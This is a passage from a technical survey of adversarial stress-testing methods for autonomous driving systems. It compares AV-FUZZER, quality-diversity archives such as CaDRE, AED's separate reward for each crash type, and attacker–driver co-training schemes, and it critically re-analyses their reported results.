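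Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's driving system, on a freeway and an urban road:

| | AV-FUZZER | Learned stress testing | Random scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in 20 hours | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Failure types in 200 hours | 5 | 2 | 1 |

AV-FUZZER found all five types of violation in the first 20 hours. The next 180 hours produced 46 more violations, all variants of those five. This suggests that more searching with the same roads and manoeuvres would have found little else. In one type, Apollo failed to anticipate that an overtaking car would cut in, and hit it from behind. In another, Apollo planned a long curve around two slow cars, kept to the plan when one of them sped up, and hit the other while driving between two lanes.

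In the comparison with reinforcement learning, a simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so 200 hours allowed only about 3,300 runs, which is very little for training a neural network. The result shows that AV-FUZZER is the better choice when simulation is this slow, but a learned attacker might find more than two types with enough training.

It is also unclear how much the restarts contributed. Li and colleagues report that the local search cut the average time per violation by a factor of about 1.8, but their efficiency comparison has no such figure for the restarts. They sorted the failures into types themselves, by the vehicles' paths and the probable defect in Apollo. This classification is closer to what a developer needs than a distance between paths, but it depends on the researchers' judgement.

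### Keeping the best test of each kind

An ordinary search discards a test that scores worse than the current best. *Quality-diversity search* keeps it if it is the best of its kind. The basic method is MAP-Elites, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes. Applied to driving tests, it works like this:

1. The tester sets up an empty archive, with features such as the cut-in gap and the tested vehicle's speed as its axes.
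2. The algorithm runs some random tests and stores each one in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks a stored test at random and changes it slightly.
4. It simulates the changed test, and measures its features and how dangerous it was.
5. If the matching cell is empty, or holds a less dangerous test, the changed test goes into that cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

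Suppose the best attack so far cuts in at 12 metres and scores 0.6, and a variation that cuts in at 25 metres scores 0.2. A search for the single best attack would drop the variation, but MAP-Elites keeps it if its cell in the archive is empty. Further changes to the variation may lead to an attack that scores 0.9, which the search could not have reached from the 12-metre attack by small improvements. The archive therefore collects local optima and also helps the search escape them.

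Go-Explore, an algorithm first developed for video games with rare rewards, applies a similar idea to moments within a run. It stores the situations it has reached, picks one, returns to it and explores from there. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics Using Go-Explore*. Go-Explore does not need a reward for closeness, so it could have avoided the trap on the TransFuser left turn, where getting closer led away from the crash. But if the simulator cannot save and restore its state, the search has to return to a stored situation by replaying the earlier actions, and in a flaky simulator these may lead to a different situation.

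*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) built an archive of driving tests from recorded traffic. Each test slightly changed the recorded steering and acceleration of one car near the tested vehicle. The archive grouped tests by three features: how much the steering changed, when the impact occurred and from which direction it came. Dividing these into 10, 20 and 20 intervals gave 4,000 cells. A collision with the tested vehicle scored 1 and a collision with another car scored 0. A run without a collision scored exp(−d), where d is the smallest distance in metres, so a miss by 1 metre scored 0.37.

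CaDRE also adjusts its search as it runs. It draws a batch of changes from a probability distribution, then shifts the distribution towards those that filled an empty cell or improved on a stored test. If no change in the batch did either, CaDRE restarts from a stored test, favouring tests with more empty cells around them. It picks test i with a probability proportional to exp(r_i/τ), where r_i is the share of neighbouring cells that are empty and a smaller τ strengthens the preference. Choosing between two tests with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it picks the first 95% of the time at τ = 0.2 and 65% of the time at τ = 1.

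With equal numbers of samples, the methods filled these shares of the archive:

| Method | Turn across traffic | Lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| Evolutionary search for the best test | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| GOOSE, a reinforcement learning method | 28% | 26% | 14% |
| 36 policy-gradient learners | 21% | 24% | 29% |
| 36 learners pushed apart | 22% | 27% | 29% |
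| CaDRE | 57% | 54% | 54% |

CaDRE filled about twice as many cells as the next best method in each scene, partly because it was the only method designed to fill them. The restart rule had a mixed effect. It raised the combined score for quality and breadth by 8% to 33% for three of five cars, and lowered it by 2% and 4% for the other two, at the better of two settings in the lane-change scene.

The two rows with 36 learners come closest to a test of ensembles. The learners trained side by side in both, but in one, Stein variational policy gradient also pushed them away from each other. This raised coverage by at most about 2 percentage points, so simply making attackers different from one another may do little to spread them over the features that the tester cares about.

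But different filled cells do not necessarily represent different types of failure, and some may hold only near misses. The tested driver followed a simple rule, braking and swerving when a car came within 5 metres in front, so it probably had few distinct faults. CaDRE changes only one car at a time, ignores lanes and barriers, and does not check who was responsible for a collision. Huang and colleagues think that some empty cells are impossible to fill, such as those for an early impact from the front when no car starts in front.

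### A separate reward for each type of crash

The archive's features describe how a crash looks. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from types of crash that a person would recognise and trains a separate team of attackers for each. The three types in its experiments were crashes during the tested vehicle's left lane change, crashes during its right lane change, and rear-end crashes.

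A language model writes the rewards, which saves the tester from designing one by hand for every type. For each type, the method works as follows:

1. The language model describes the crash, gives examples, and sets out when the tested vehicle would be responsible for it.
2. From this and a description of the simulator, it writes six reward functions as program code.
3. MAPPO trains a team of attackers with each reward.
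4. A person watches videos of the crashes, checks them against written criteria and selects the best reward.
5. The selected teams for all the types produce a collection of runs, which the method sorts by crash type and responsibility.
6. A neural network learns from these runs to recognise the intended crash, and a new team trains with both this network and the selected reward.

The reward selected for left lane changes first checks that the tested vehicle was changing lanes to the left before the collision. It also limits how sharply the attackers may steer and accelerate, and checks whether the tested vehicle was to blame.

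The neural network in step 6 is a *preference model*. It gives every step of a run a score, and training compares a run that contains the intended crash with one that does not. If the scores add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability of preferring the intended crash is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 1, P is 0.88. Training minimises −ln P, which pushes the totals further apart. The new team then loses reward when it causes a crash of another type.

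The preference model made a large difference in one case, with three attackers on a highway against the D3QN driver from the STARS tests. A team trained only with the language model's reward for left lane changes caused the intended crash in 37% of the collected runs, and another 62% ended in crashes that did not count. Adding the preference model raised the share of intended crashes to 89%. There was less room for improvement where the selected reward already worked well.

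Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, so a tester today might need fewer candidate rewards.

### How AED counts failure types

Qiu and colleagues compared AED with VDARS, a team method from the group that developed STARS. They trained three teams with each method. Each AED team had a different reward, while the VDARS teams shared one hand-written reward and used different random seeds.

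They did not simply count the types. The most common type in the first team's responsible failures counts as 1. For each later team, they set aside the types already counted and take the most common of the rest. This adds its share of that team's responsible failures, not a full point. An invented example shows how this works:

| Team | Left | Right | Rear-end | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, team 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
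| One reward, team 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 |
| One reward, team 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.30** |
| Left-lane-change reward | 95% | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| Right-lane-change reward | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Rear-end reward | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.80 |
| **Total** | | | | **2.70** |

AED scored at or near the maximum of 3 in every setting, while VDARS usually scored between 1 and 2. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training with a single reward leads to too little exploration.

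The scoring rule exaggerates the difference because it measures specialisation more than coverage. In the example, every team with the common reward found all three types, so a developer who looked through their crashes would have seen all three faults. If the three teams have the same mix of failures, their total is 2 minus the share of the most common type, which is only 1.67 even when the three types are equally common. A method can score higher only if its teams specialise in different types, which AED's teams do by design.

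### What a third attacker added on the highway

The rates for each type of crash are more informative. These are the shares of highway runs that ended in a responsible failure of the given type:

| Driver and crash | VDARS, 2 attackers | VDARS, 3 attackers | AED, 2 attackers | AED, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, left | 34.2% | 44.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Value iteration, right | 39.6% | 26.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
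| Value iteration, rear-end | 2.3% | 1.5% | 60.6% | 95.6% |
| Robust value iteration, left | 61.9% | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust value iteration, right | 11.2% | 5.1% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| Robust value iteration, rear-end | 1.5% | 0.9% | 63.9% | 82.2% |
| D3QN, left | 25.8% | 58.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| D3QN, right | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12.2% |
| D3QN, rear-end | 1.9% | 0% | 31.1% | 55.0% |

For each driver and team size here, the three VDARS rates add up to the total success rate that Liu and colleagues had reported for STARS. Against value iteration with two attackers, for example, 34.2%, 39.6% and 2.3% add up to 76.1%. The figures therefore almost certainly come from the same experiment, and they give a breakdown that the STARS totals did not.

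Adding a third attacker made the failures less varied. Against value iteration, left-lane-change failures rose from 34.2% to 44.4%, while right-lane-change failures fell from 39.6% to 26.9%. Against robust value iteration, the attackers' total success rose, but the effective number of failure types fell from 1.7 to 1.3. Against D3QN, the attackers' success doubled, but every failure with three attackers was a left lane change.

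The small changes in rear-end crashes mean little. Against value iteration with two attackers, the three types make up 45%, 52% and 3% of the failures, and the other shares are whole percentages too. This suggests that the shares in each setting come from a sample of about 100 failures. If so, the fall in rear-end crashes from 2.3% to 1.5% reflects three crashes in one sample and two in the other.

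AED's advantage is also smaller than it appears in the table. Its 100% and 95% come from two different teams, whereas a single VDARS team divides its runs among all the failure types. If the three AED teams with two attackers each got a third of the runs against value iteration, 33% of all runs would end in a left-lane-change failure, 32% in a right-lane-change failure and 20% in a rear-end crash. The corresponding VDARS rates are 34%, 40% and 2%, so AED's clear gain is in rear-end crashes.

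The D3QN results are the best evidence for separate rewards. VDARS found no right-lane-change failures, while two AED attackers rewarded for that crash caused it in every run. The driver had a serious fault that attackers trained with the common reward did not expose. However, AED's rewards may also have allowed attackers to do things that VDARS penalised. A useful control would keep the VDARS reward but give its collision bonus only for right-lane-change crashes.

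With three attackers, AED's rate for the same crash fell from 100% to 12.2%. The larger team probably got stuck in a worse joint policy, so a dedicated reward does not remove the local optima that come with cooperation.

### Mixed results at the roundabout

AED did much less well at the roundabout:

| Driver and crash | VDARS, 2 attackers | VDARS, 3 attackers | AED, 2 attackers | AED, 3 attackers |
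|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, left | 2.6% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Value iteration, right | 11.1% | 13.3% | 10.6% | 24.4% |
| Value iteration, rear-end | 6.1% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 17.8% |
| Robust value iteration, left | 1.7% | 2.7% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Robust value iteration, right | 12.2% | 17.0% | 10.6% | 16.1% |
| Robust value iteration, rear-end | 13.9% | 7.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| D3QN, left | 0.6% | 0% | 8.9% | 0% |
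| D3QN, right | 1.5% | 0% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| D3QN, rear-end | 5.3% | 0% | 21.7% | 5.0% |

AED had the higher rate in 13 of 18 comparisons and the lower rate in four, and the two tied at zero in one. Several of the differences are too small to interpret. Nearly all of AED's rates are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that each rate is based on about 180 runs. A rate of 6.7% would then be 12 failures, with a standard error of almost 2 percentage points.

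The zeros for VDARS with three attackers against D3QN are suspicious. Liu and colleagues had reported a 20.8% success rate for STARS in that setting, and the totals agree in all the other settings. AED's lead in the three-attacker D3QN setting may therefore come from an error or a different set of runs.

Dividing the runs equally among the three AED teams reverses some of the results. With two attackers against value iteration, the AED teams would cause left, right and rear-end failures in 2.2%, 3.5% and 2.2% of all runs, compared with 2.6%, 11.1% and 6.1% for VDARS. When crashes are hard to cause, a team that can use any opportunity may find more failures of every type than specialists that have to wait for a chance to cause one particular type.

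Adding a third attacker did not narrow the range of VDARS failures much at the roundabout. The effective number of failure types fell from 2.6 to 2.4 against value iteration and stayed at 2.4 against robust value iteration. The narrowing on the highway may therefore depend on the road, for example on how easily three cars can push the tested vehicle towards the same side.

### The cost of specialists, and the types nobody names

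The comparison also gave AED more training. Each team trained for 10 million steps. If that includes the teams for the six candidate rewards for each type, three types require 18 candidate teams and three final ones, or 210 million steps, compared with 30 million for the three VDARS teams. With 210 million steps, a tester could have trained 21 VDARS teams with different seeds, which might have found more types without any new rewards.

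AED (Automatic discovery of Effective and Diverse vulnerabilities) is not fully automatic, because people write the criteria for judging crashes and select the rewards. This is a reasonable use of their time if it replaces designing rewards by hand. But both their work and the amount of simulation grow with the number of types. At the same rate, 20 types would need 140 teams.

The more serious limit is that a person or a language model has to name the failure types in advance, so no team trains for a fault missing from the list. The preference model makes this worse. It is trained with crashes of other types as examples to avoid, so it can steer attackers away from a new fault they have found by chance. A tester can reduce this problem by saving and inspecting the rejected crashes. If some share an unfamiliar cause, that cause can become a new type with its own team.

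It is still common to write a separate objective for each category of scenario. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) observes that most methods it compares do this to guide one designated attacker. Liu, Guo and colleagues argue that a search is less able to expose unforeseen failures when its threats are predefined. In their method, ScenGE, a language model writes the threat using traffic rules and records of real accidents. These sources make the list of threats longer and better grounded, but a driving system can also fail in ways that human drivers do not, and accident records will contain few of those failures.

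In *EvoDrive* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents improve the programs that generate the tests, rather than only the rewards. One agent uses a memory of earlier attempts to propose changes, and others reject implausible candidates. A learned evaluator then chooses which proposals to simulate. Nie and colleagues warn that unconstrained agents tend to reduce several goals to a single score, which can also narrow the search.

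EvoDrive counters this with a *Pareto archive*. A candidate stays in the archive unless another is at least as good on both attack strength and realism, and better on at least one. Suppose three candidates score (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6) on the two goals. The archive keeps the first two and drops the third, because the second is better on both. In tests on MetaDrive and CARLA, EvoDrive found better combinations of attack strength and realism for several generators.

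This preserves different trade-offs, but not necessarily different faults. If the candidate with 0.6 and 0.6 were the only one to expose a fault in right lane changes, the archive would still drop it. Keeping a separate Pareto archive for each known failure type, plus one for crashes that fit none of them, would prevent that.

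## Attackers that compete, and driving systems that learn to resist them

In most of the experiments so far, the driving system stayed the same throughout training and the attackers had no reason to oppose one another. An attacker with a reliable crash could therefore keep repeating it. Competition can make the repeated crash less rewarding, and it comes in three forms:

- Attackers in one scene can have conflicting goals. For example, one gains a point if the tested vehicle crashes while changing lane to the left and loses a point if it crashes while changing to the right, and its rival has the opposite reward.
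- Attackers can compete for discoveries, so that each earns less, or nothing, for a failure that a rival has also found.
- The opponent can be the driving system itself, which developers retrain to resist the attackers.

Retraining the driving system is common, and at least seven driving studies did it between 2019 and 2026, although in the 2019 study the adversary was not another road user. Two experiments resemble competition between attackers, but neither tests it directly. In TrafficGamer, a traffic simulator, vehicles compete for road space, but none earns a reward for making a driving system fail. Corso, Du and colleagues gave a bonus for failures unlike earlier ones, but they used a single search and compared its failures only with its own earlier ones.

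### Sharing the credit for a crash

Suppose two attackers train separately against a driver with two faults. The driver crashes in 60% of runs when an attacker cuts in and in 50% when an attacker brakes. If each attacker earns 1 point per crash, both will end up cutting in.

Now suppose the attackers split the point whenever both use the same kind of crash. If both cut in, each averages 0.3 points, so either one can raise its average to 0.5 by switching to braking. The other then averages the full 0.6, and neither gains by switching again.

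This stops working if the second fault is much harder to exploit. If braking caused a crash in only 25% of runs, both attackers would keep cutting in, because each would expect 0.3 points from cutting in and only 0.25 from braking. A rule that gives no points for a failure a rival found first would still push the second attacker towards braking. But under either rule, an attacker could collect extra points by varying a crash just enough for it to count as a new type.

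### Why a retrained driver moves the attacker on

In the earlier example with three manoeuvres, the attacker ended up cutting in 95% of the time and braking 4% of the time. Suppose developers then retrain the driver so that cutting in causes a crash in only 10% of runs. The attacker's average crash rate drops from 59% to about 12%, so braking, at 50%, is again much better than average. The gradient component for braking is 0.04 × (0.5 − 0.115) = +0.015, and the attacker gradually shifts to braking. It does so without exploring more than before, because the repair has changed which attack works best. If the attacker had stopped braking altogether, it would first have to rediscover that braking works.

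*Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) compares a fixed driver with one that keeps learning. The attacker (the "teacher") earns a reward if the driver (the "student") crashes in a scene that the attacker can drive through safely. The attacker's success kept rising against the fixed driver, because it could go on exploiting the same weaknesses, but levelled off against the learning driver, which kept improving on a separate set of dangerous scenes. An attacker whose success levels off has therefore not necessarily stopped finding new situations.

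Zhang, Biswas and colleagues also used the teacher's scenes to train two other driving systems. After this training, neither system collided in the dangerous test scenes. When trained instead on scenes from a method that optimises each attack separately, the systems collided in 6.2% and 50.9% of those scenes. The researchers suggest that optimising attacks separately gets stuck in local optima that the teacher has learned to avoid, but they did not test this explanation or count failure types.

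### A cycle between two bad habits

Retraining can also bring an old weakness back. Suppose the attacker has two options. It can brake hard ahead of the tested vehicle, or it can feint by drifting towards the lane line, so that an overcautious driver brakes for nothing and the car behind hits it. These are invented crash rates for three kinds of driver:

| | Follows too closely | Brakes too readily | Balanced |
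|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker brakes ahead | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Attacker feints | 10% | 50% | 15% |

1. The first driver follows too closely. The attacker learns to brake ahead, and 60% of runs end in a crash.
2. Developers retrain the driver against this attack. Braking too readily gives the lowest crash rate, 10%.
3. The attacker switches to feinting, and the crash rate rises to 50%.
4. Developers retrain the driver against feinting. Following too closely now gives the lowest rate, 10%, so the original weakness returns.

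The attacker then goes back to braking ahead, and the cycle repeats. Each step is an improvement against the current opponent, but the search finds nothing new after step 3. It never produces the balanced driver, because against either attack alone, one of the bad habits does slightly better than balanced driving.

Some studies run too few training rounds to reveal a cycle. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains a driver, then attackers against it, then a new driver against those attackers. In the example, this procedure would end at step 2 with a crash rate of 10%, which would look like a success.

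*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), which studies attackers and defenders outside driving, argues that such cycles are useful because defenders have to keep old skills in case an attacker exploits the same weaknesses again. This works only if one policy can hold all the skills and training rewards it for keeping them. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), alternating training made both sides forget. Some controllers could no longer handle conditions they had met earlier, and later attackers disrupted a fixed expert controller less than the first attacker had.

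### Training against past opponents

One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Against an even mix of the two attacks, the driver that follows too closely crashes in 35% of runs, the one that brakes too readily in 30%, and the balanced driver in 15%. The balanced driver is the best choice when feints make up between an eighth and nine-tenths of the attacks.

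*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) compared fictitious self-play with ordinary alternating training. The car had to keep its lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road, and leaving the road counted as a collision. The adversary disturbed the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum.

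In each of the 4,000 rounds of alternating training, the driver received five updates while the adversary stayed fixed, then the roles switched. In fictitious self-play, each side had one network that learned the best response to the opponent's average behaviour and another that learned to imitate its own side's stored past behaviour. The second network gave the opponent an average to train against.

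Ma and colleagues also compared two rewards for the adversary. The first was the exact opposite of the driver's reward, and it led the adversary to apply the strongest disturbance almost every time. The driver became too cautious, got stuck at a poor level of performance or overfitted to that one disturbance. The second reward gave the adversary extra points for staying below the maximum disturbance, which encouraged it to use the smallest one that still caused trouble.

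Only fictitious self-play with the second reward made the driver more robust overall. That driver had no failures even against a new adversary trained specifically to attack it. Most of the other combinations did worse than ordinary training on both safety and efficiency, so averaging over past opponents was not enough alone. The experiment had no traffic on the road, so it cannot show whether the method finds more types of crash.

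*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, is a more general method (*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, 2021) that includes fictitious self-play as a special case. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes the procedure, which for driving would look like this:

1. Keep a set of drivers and a set of attackers.
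2. Run every driver against every attacker and record the average results.
3. Calculate how often each side should use each of its policies.
4. Train a new driver and a new attacker against the opposing mix, and add them to the sets.

With 20 drivers, 20 attackers and 50 runs per pairing, step 2 takes 20,000 runs. At the 3.6 minutes per run that Li and colleagues reported for Apollo, that is 1,200 hours on one simulator. The new policies can also overfit to the opponents weighted most heavily in the current mix. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes a variant that rewards a new policy partly for the diversity it adds, which makes it similar to a competition for discoveries.

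According to *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, added "exploiters" that train to find the main players' weaknesses. Exploiters have much the same job as attackers in a driving test. The main players also faced past versions, to prevent forgetting.

Drone racing offers some evidence that varied opponents help. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four drones together. The drones almost never collided with their training partners, but when each raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the course on average. Drones that had trained against past versions completed about 90%. An attacker that trains with only one driver could similarly learn tricks that work only on that driver.

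### When the attackers are too strong

Overly strong adversaries cause the same problem in traffic. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) adapted Wachi's attackers to dense traffic. At a bottleneck, one driver's success rate was 91.2% in ordinary traffic and 2.4% against these attackers. Drivers trained in alternation with the attackers did worst in unfamiliar traffic.

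Zhang, Xue and colleagues then limited what the attackers could do. The cars normally share how much each driver values its own progress compared with that of others. The adversary could falsify only what they shared about the tested vehicle, and the policy that turned this information into driving stayed fixed. These attackers lowered the same driver's success rate only to 85.2%, but training against them gave the highest success rates in unfamiliar traffic on all four types of road.

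A driving system learns little from an attack that no driver could survive. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that unconstrained adversarial training can remove the learning signal and leave the driver overly conservative. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues observed this when they stopped requiring the teacher to be able to solve its own scenes. The student's collision rate fell from 8.8% to 2.1% in dangerous scenes but rose from 0% to 1.75% on ordinary highways, where it made unnecessary and extreme evasive manoeuvres. A developer who tested only the dangerous scenes would have chosen the worse driver, much as in step 2 of the cycle.

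### How much an adapting attacker adds

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which alternates between improving the driver and updating a model that proposes paths for an attacking car. For each scene, the method uses the driver's recent behaviour to estimate its return J against every proposed path, then picks a path with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ). A moderate τ of 0.1 worked best; when τ was close to 0, the method always picked the worst case and overwhelmed the driver early in training.

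The table shows drivers' average crash rates in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attack. Each figure combines results from six learning algorithms with five seeds each.

| Training | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 32.0% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed path model | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 with an updated path model | 24.0% |

Most of the improvement came without updating the attacker's model. The fixed version still adapts somewhat, because it chooses among the proposed paths according to the current driver's weaknesses. ADV-0 can also find failures other than crashes, such as stalling at an intersection, because its attacker tries to lower the driver's whole reward. These results measure how good the driver is and don't count the types of failure the attacker found.

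### Exploitability and TrafficGamer

*Exploitability* measures how much players could still gain by changing their own policies. For player i, the gap is

gapᵢ = Vᵢ(best response to the others) − Vᵢ(current policy)

where V is the expected return and the other players keep their policies. In step 1 of the cycle, the driver could reduce its crash rate from 60% to 10%, a gap of 50 percentage points, while the attacker's gap is 0. If the driver is balanced and the attacker uses both attacks equally often, both gaps are 0. This is an *equilibrium*, because neither side gains by changing alone.

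*TrafficGamer* (Qiao, Quan and colleagues, 2024) searches for equilibria among vehicles, each rewarded for reaching its own destination, staying in its lane, avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit. The method starts with a model trained on recorded driving, then improves each vehicle's policy while the others stay fixed. It penalises large departures from recorded driving and from the vehicle's previous policy.

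The target is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the vehicles' choices may depend on one another but no vehicle would gain by committing in advance to a different policy. Testers can make the traffic more competitive by reducing either the required distance between vehicles or the weight given to rare, bad outcomes.

To estimate the gaps, Qiao and colleagues froze all the vehicles except one, trained that one further and measured how much it gained. The table gives the average gap for five vehicles, and lower is better:

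| Road | MAPPO | Self-play | TrafficGamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-junction | 6.73 | 8.74 | 5.30 |
| Dense intersection | 7.63 | 3.54 | 5.85 |
| Roundabout | 4.75 | 18.47 | 5.21 |
| Dual-lane intersection | 6.29 | 2.74 | 4.80 |
| T-junction | 6.26 | 8.68 | 3.73 |
| Merge | 7.27 | 4.15 | 3.26 |

TrafficGamer had a smaller gap than MAPPO on every road except the roundabout. Qiao and colleagues conclude that MAPPO explores the joint policy space inefficiently. MAPPO's trajectories were also the least varied on average, with a distance score of 0.36, compared with 2.0 for TrafficGamer. These results matter for driving tests because STARS and AED train their attackers with MAPPO.

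The evidence is indirect, however. The experiment did not isolate exploration from the other differences between the methods, and it used a version of MAPPO for agents with separate policies, whereas the attackers in STARS share one. Self-play had the smallest gap on two roads, and two intersections account for three-quarters of TrafficGamer's total diversity score. The measured gaps may also be too low, because a vehicle that gets stuck in a local optimum during the extra training will appear to have little left to gain.

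Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee good coverage of failures. If every vehicle drives sensibly and none can gain by changing its behavior, exploitability is 0, even though the search may have found no failures.

### Rewarding attackers for causing uncertainty

In ordinary self-play, one policy drives many cars with the same kind of goal, so the cars can learn to accommodate one another. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes self-play drivers that relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage of self-play over training a single driver.

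In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 16 of the 32 cars in each run a different goal. These "probing" cars earn an extra reward for making the three nearest cars less certain, while the other 16 drive normally. All the cars share one network, which receives a signal that sets each car's role.

To measure uncertainty, the method runs a car's network five times, each time with randomly chosen parts switched off. It adds the spread of the five value estimates to a measure of how much the five action choices disagree. Suppose the value estimates are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, with a standard deviation of 0.63. When a probing car moves closer, they become 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with a standard deviation of 2.83. If nothing else changes, the probing car receives a reward of (2.83 − 0.63)/3 = 0.73.

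The reward depends on the increase in uncertainty, so a probing car gains nothing by staying near a car that is already uncertain. As the drivers learn to handle a situation, their estimates should agree more closely and the reward for creating it should shrink. This gives the probing cars an incentive to find other weaknesses, and nobody has to list the failure types in advance.

Uncertainty predicted failure. Marvi and colleagues divided about 113,000 drives into ten equal groups by the network's uncertainty. The car collided, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01% of drives in the least uncertain group and 14.96% in the most uncertain. The least uncertain group still included about 114 failures. A network that always follows too closely may have low uncertainty when it does so, and the probing reward gives attackers little incentive to find such a fault.

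On the Waymo data used for training, slightly more cars reached their goal without a collision under the trained policy than under ordinary self-play (99.41% against 99.29%). The improvement was larger on two unfamiliar datasets, from 97.97% to 99.12% and from 78.03% to 82.39%. However, the reported collision rate on the Waymo data also rose, from 1.92% to 2.25%. This rate probably counts something different, because if 99.41% of cars reached their goal without a collision, at most about 0.6% can have collided.

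To measure diversity, Marvi and colleagues reduced the driver's internal state, the numbers the network uses to summarise the situation, to three dimensions and divided that space into 8,000 cells. The policy trained with probing visited 35.7% of the cells, against 19.3% for the one trained with ordinary self-play. This suggests that the driver distinguished a wider range of situations, but it doesn't show that the probing cars caused more types of failure. It also doesn't show that probing was responsible for the difference, because the self-play policy had also trained without randomly switching off parts of the network.

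### Judging a fixed release

A developer can use all these methods to build a better driver, but a tester usually has to judge one fixed release. If the release is the driver from step 1 of the cycle, which follows too closely, it crashes in 10% of runs when an attacker feints. The search will give a crash rate of 50% for feinting, because that figure comes from a later driver that retraining made more vulnerable to feints.

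Testing with only the last attacker can also make the release look safer than it is. If training stops after step 3, the tester has an attacker that feints and causes a crash in 10% of the release's runs, while the attacker from step 1 would have caused crashes in 60%. The tester should therefore save the attackers from every round, run them all against an unchanged copy of the release, and count only the failures in those runs. Developers can run the same collection against each new version, which would reveal the returning weakness at step 4.

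An outside tester often cannot retrain the driving system or see its network's uncertainty. The tester can train attackers against a substitute, but still has to check each failure on the released system.

Changing the attacker's reward can also push it towards other failures, without changing the driver. In the example with three manoeuvres, suppose the tester finds the cut-in fault and then reduces the reward for a cut-in crash from 1 to 0.1. Cutting in is now worth 0.06 points per run and braking 0.5, so the attacker would score more by switching to braking. Because the driver stays the same, every failure found is in the release being tested. However, the tester has to recognise the failure type during training, which isn't necessary when retraining the driver.
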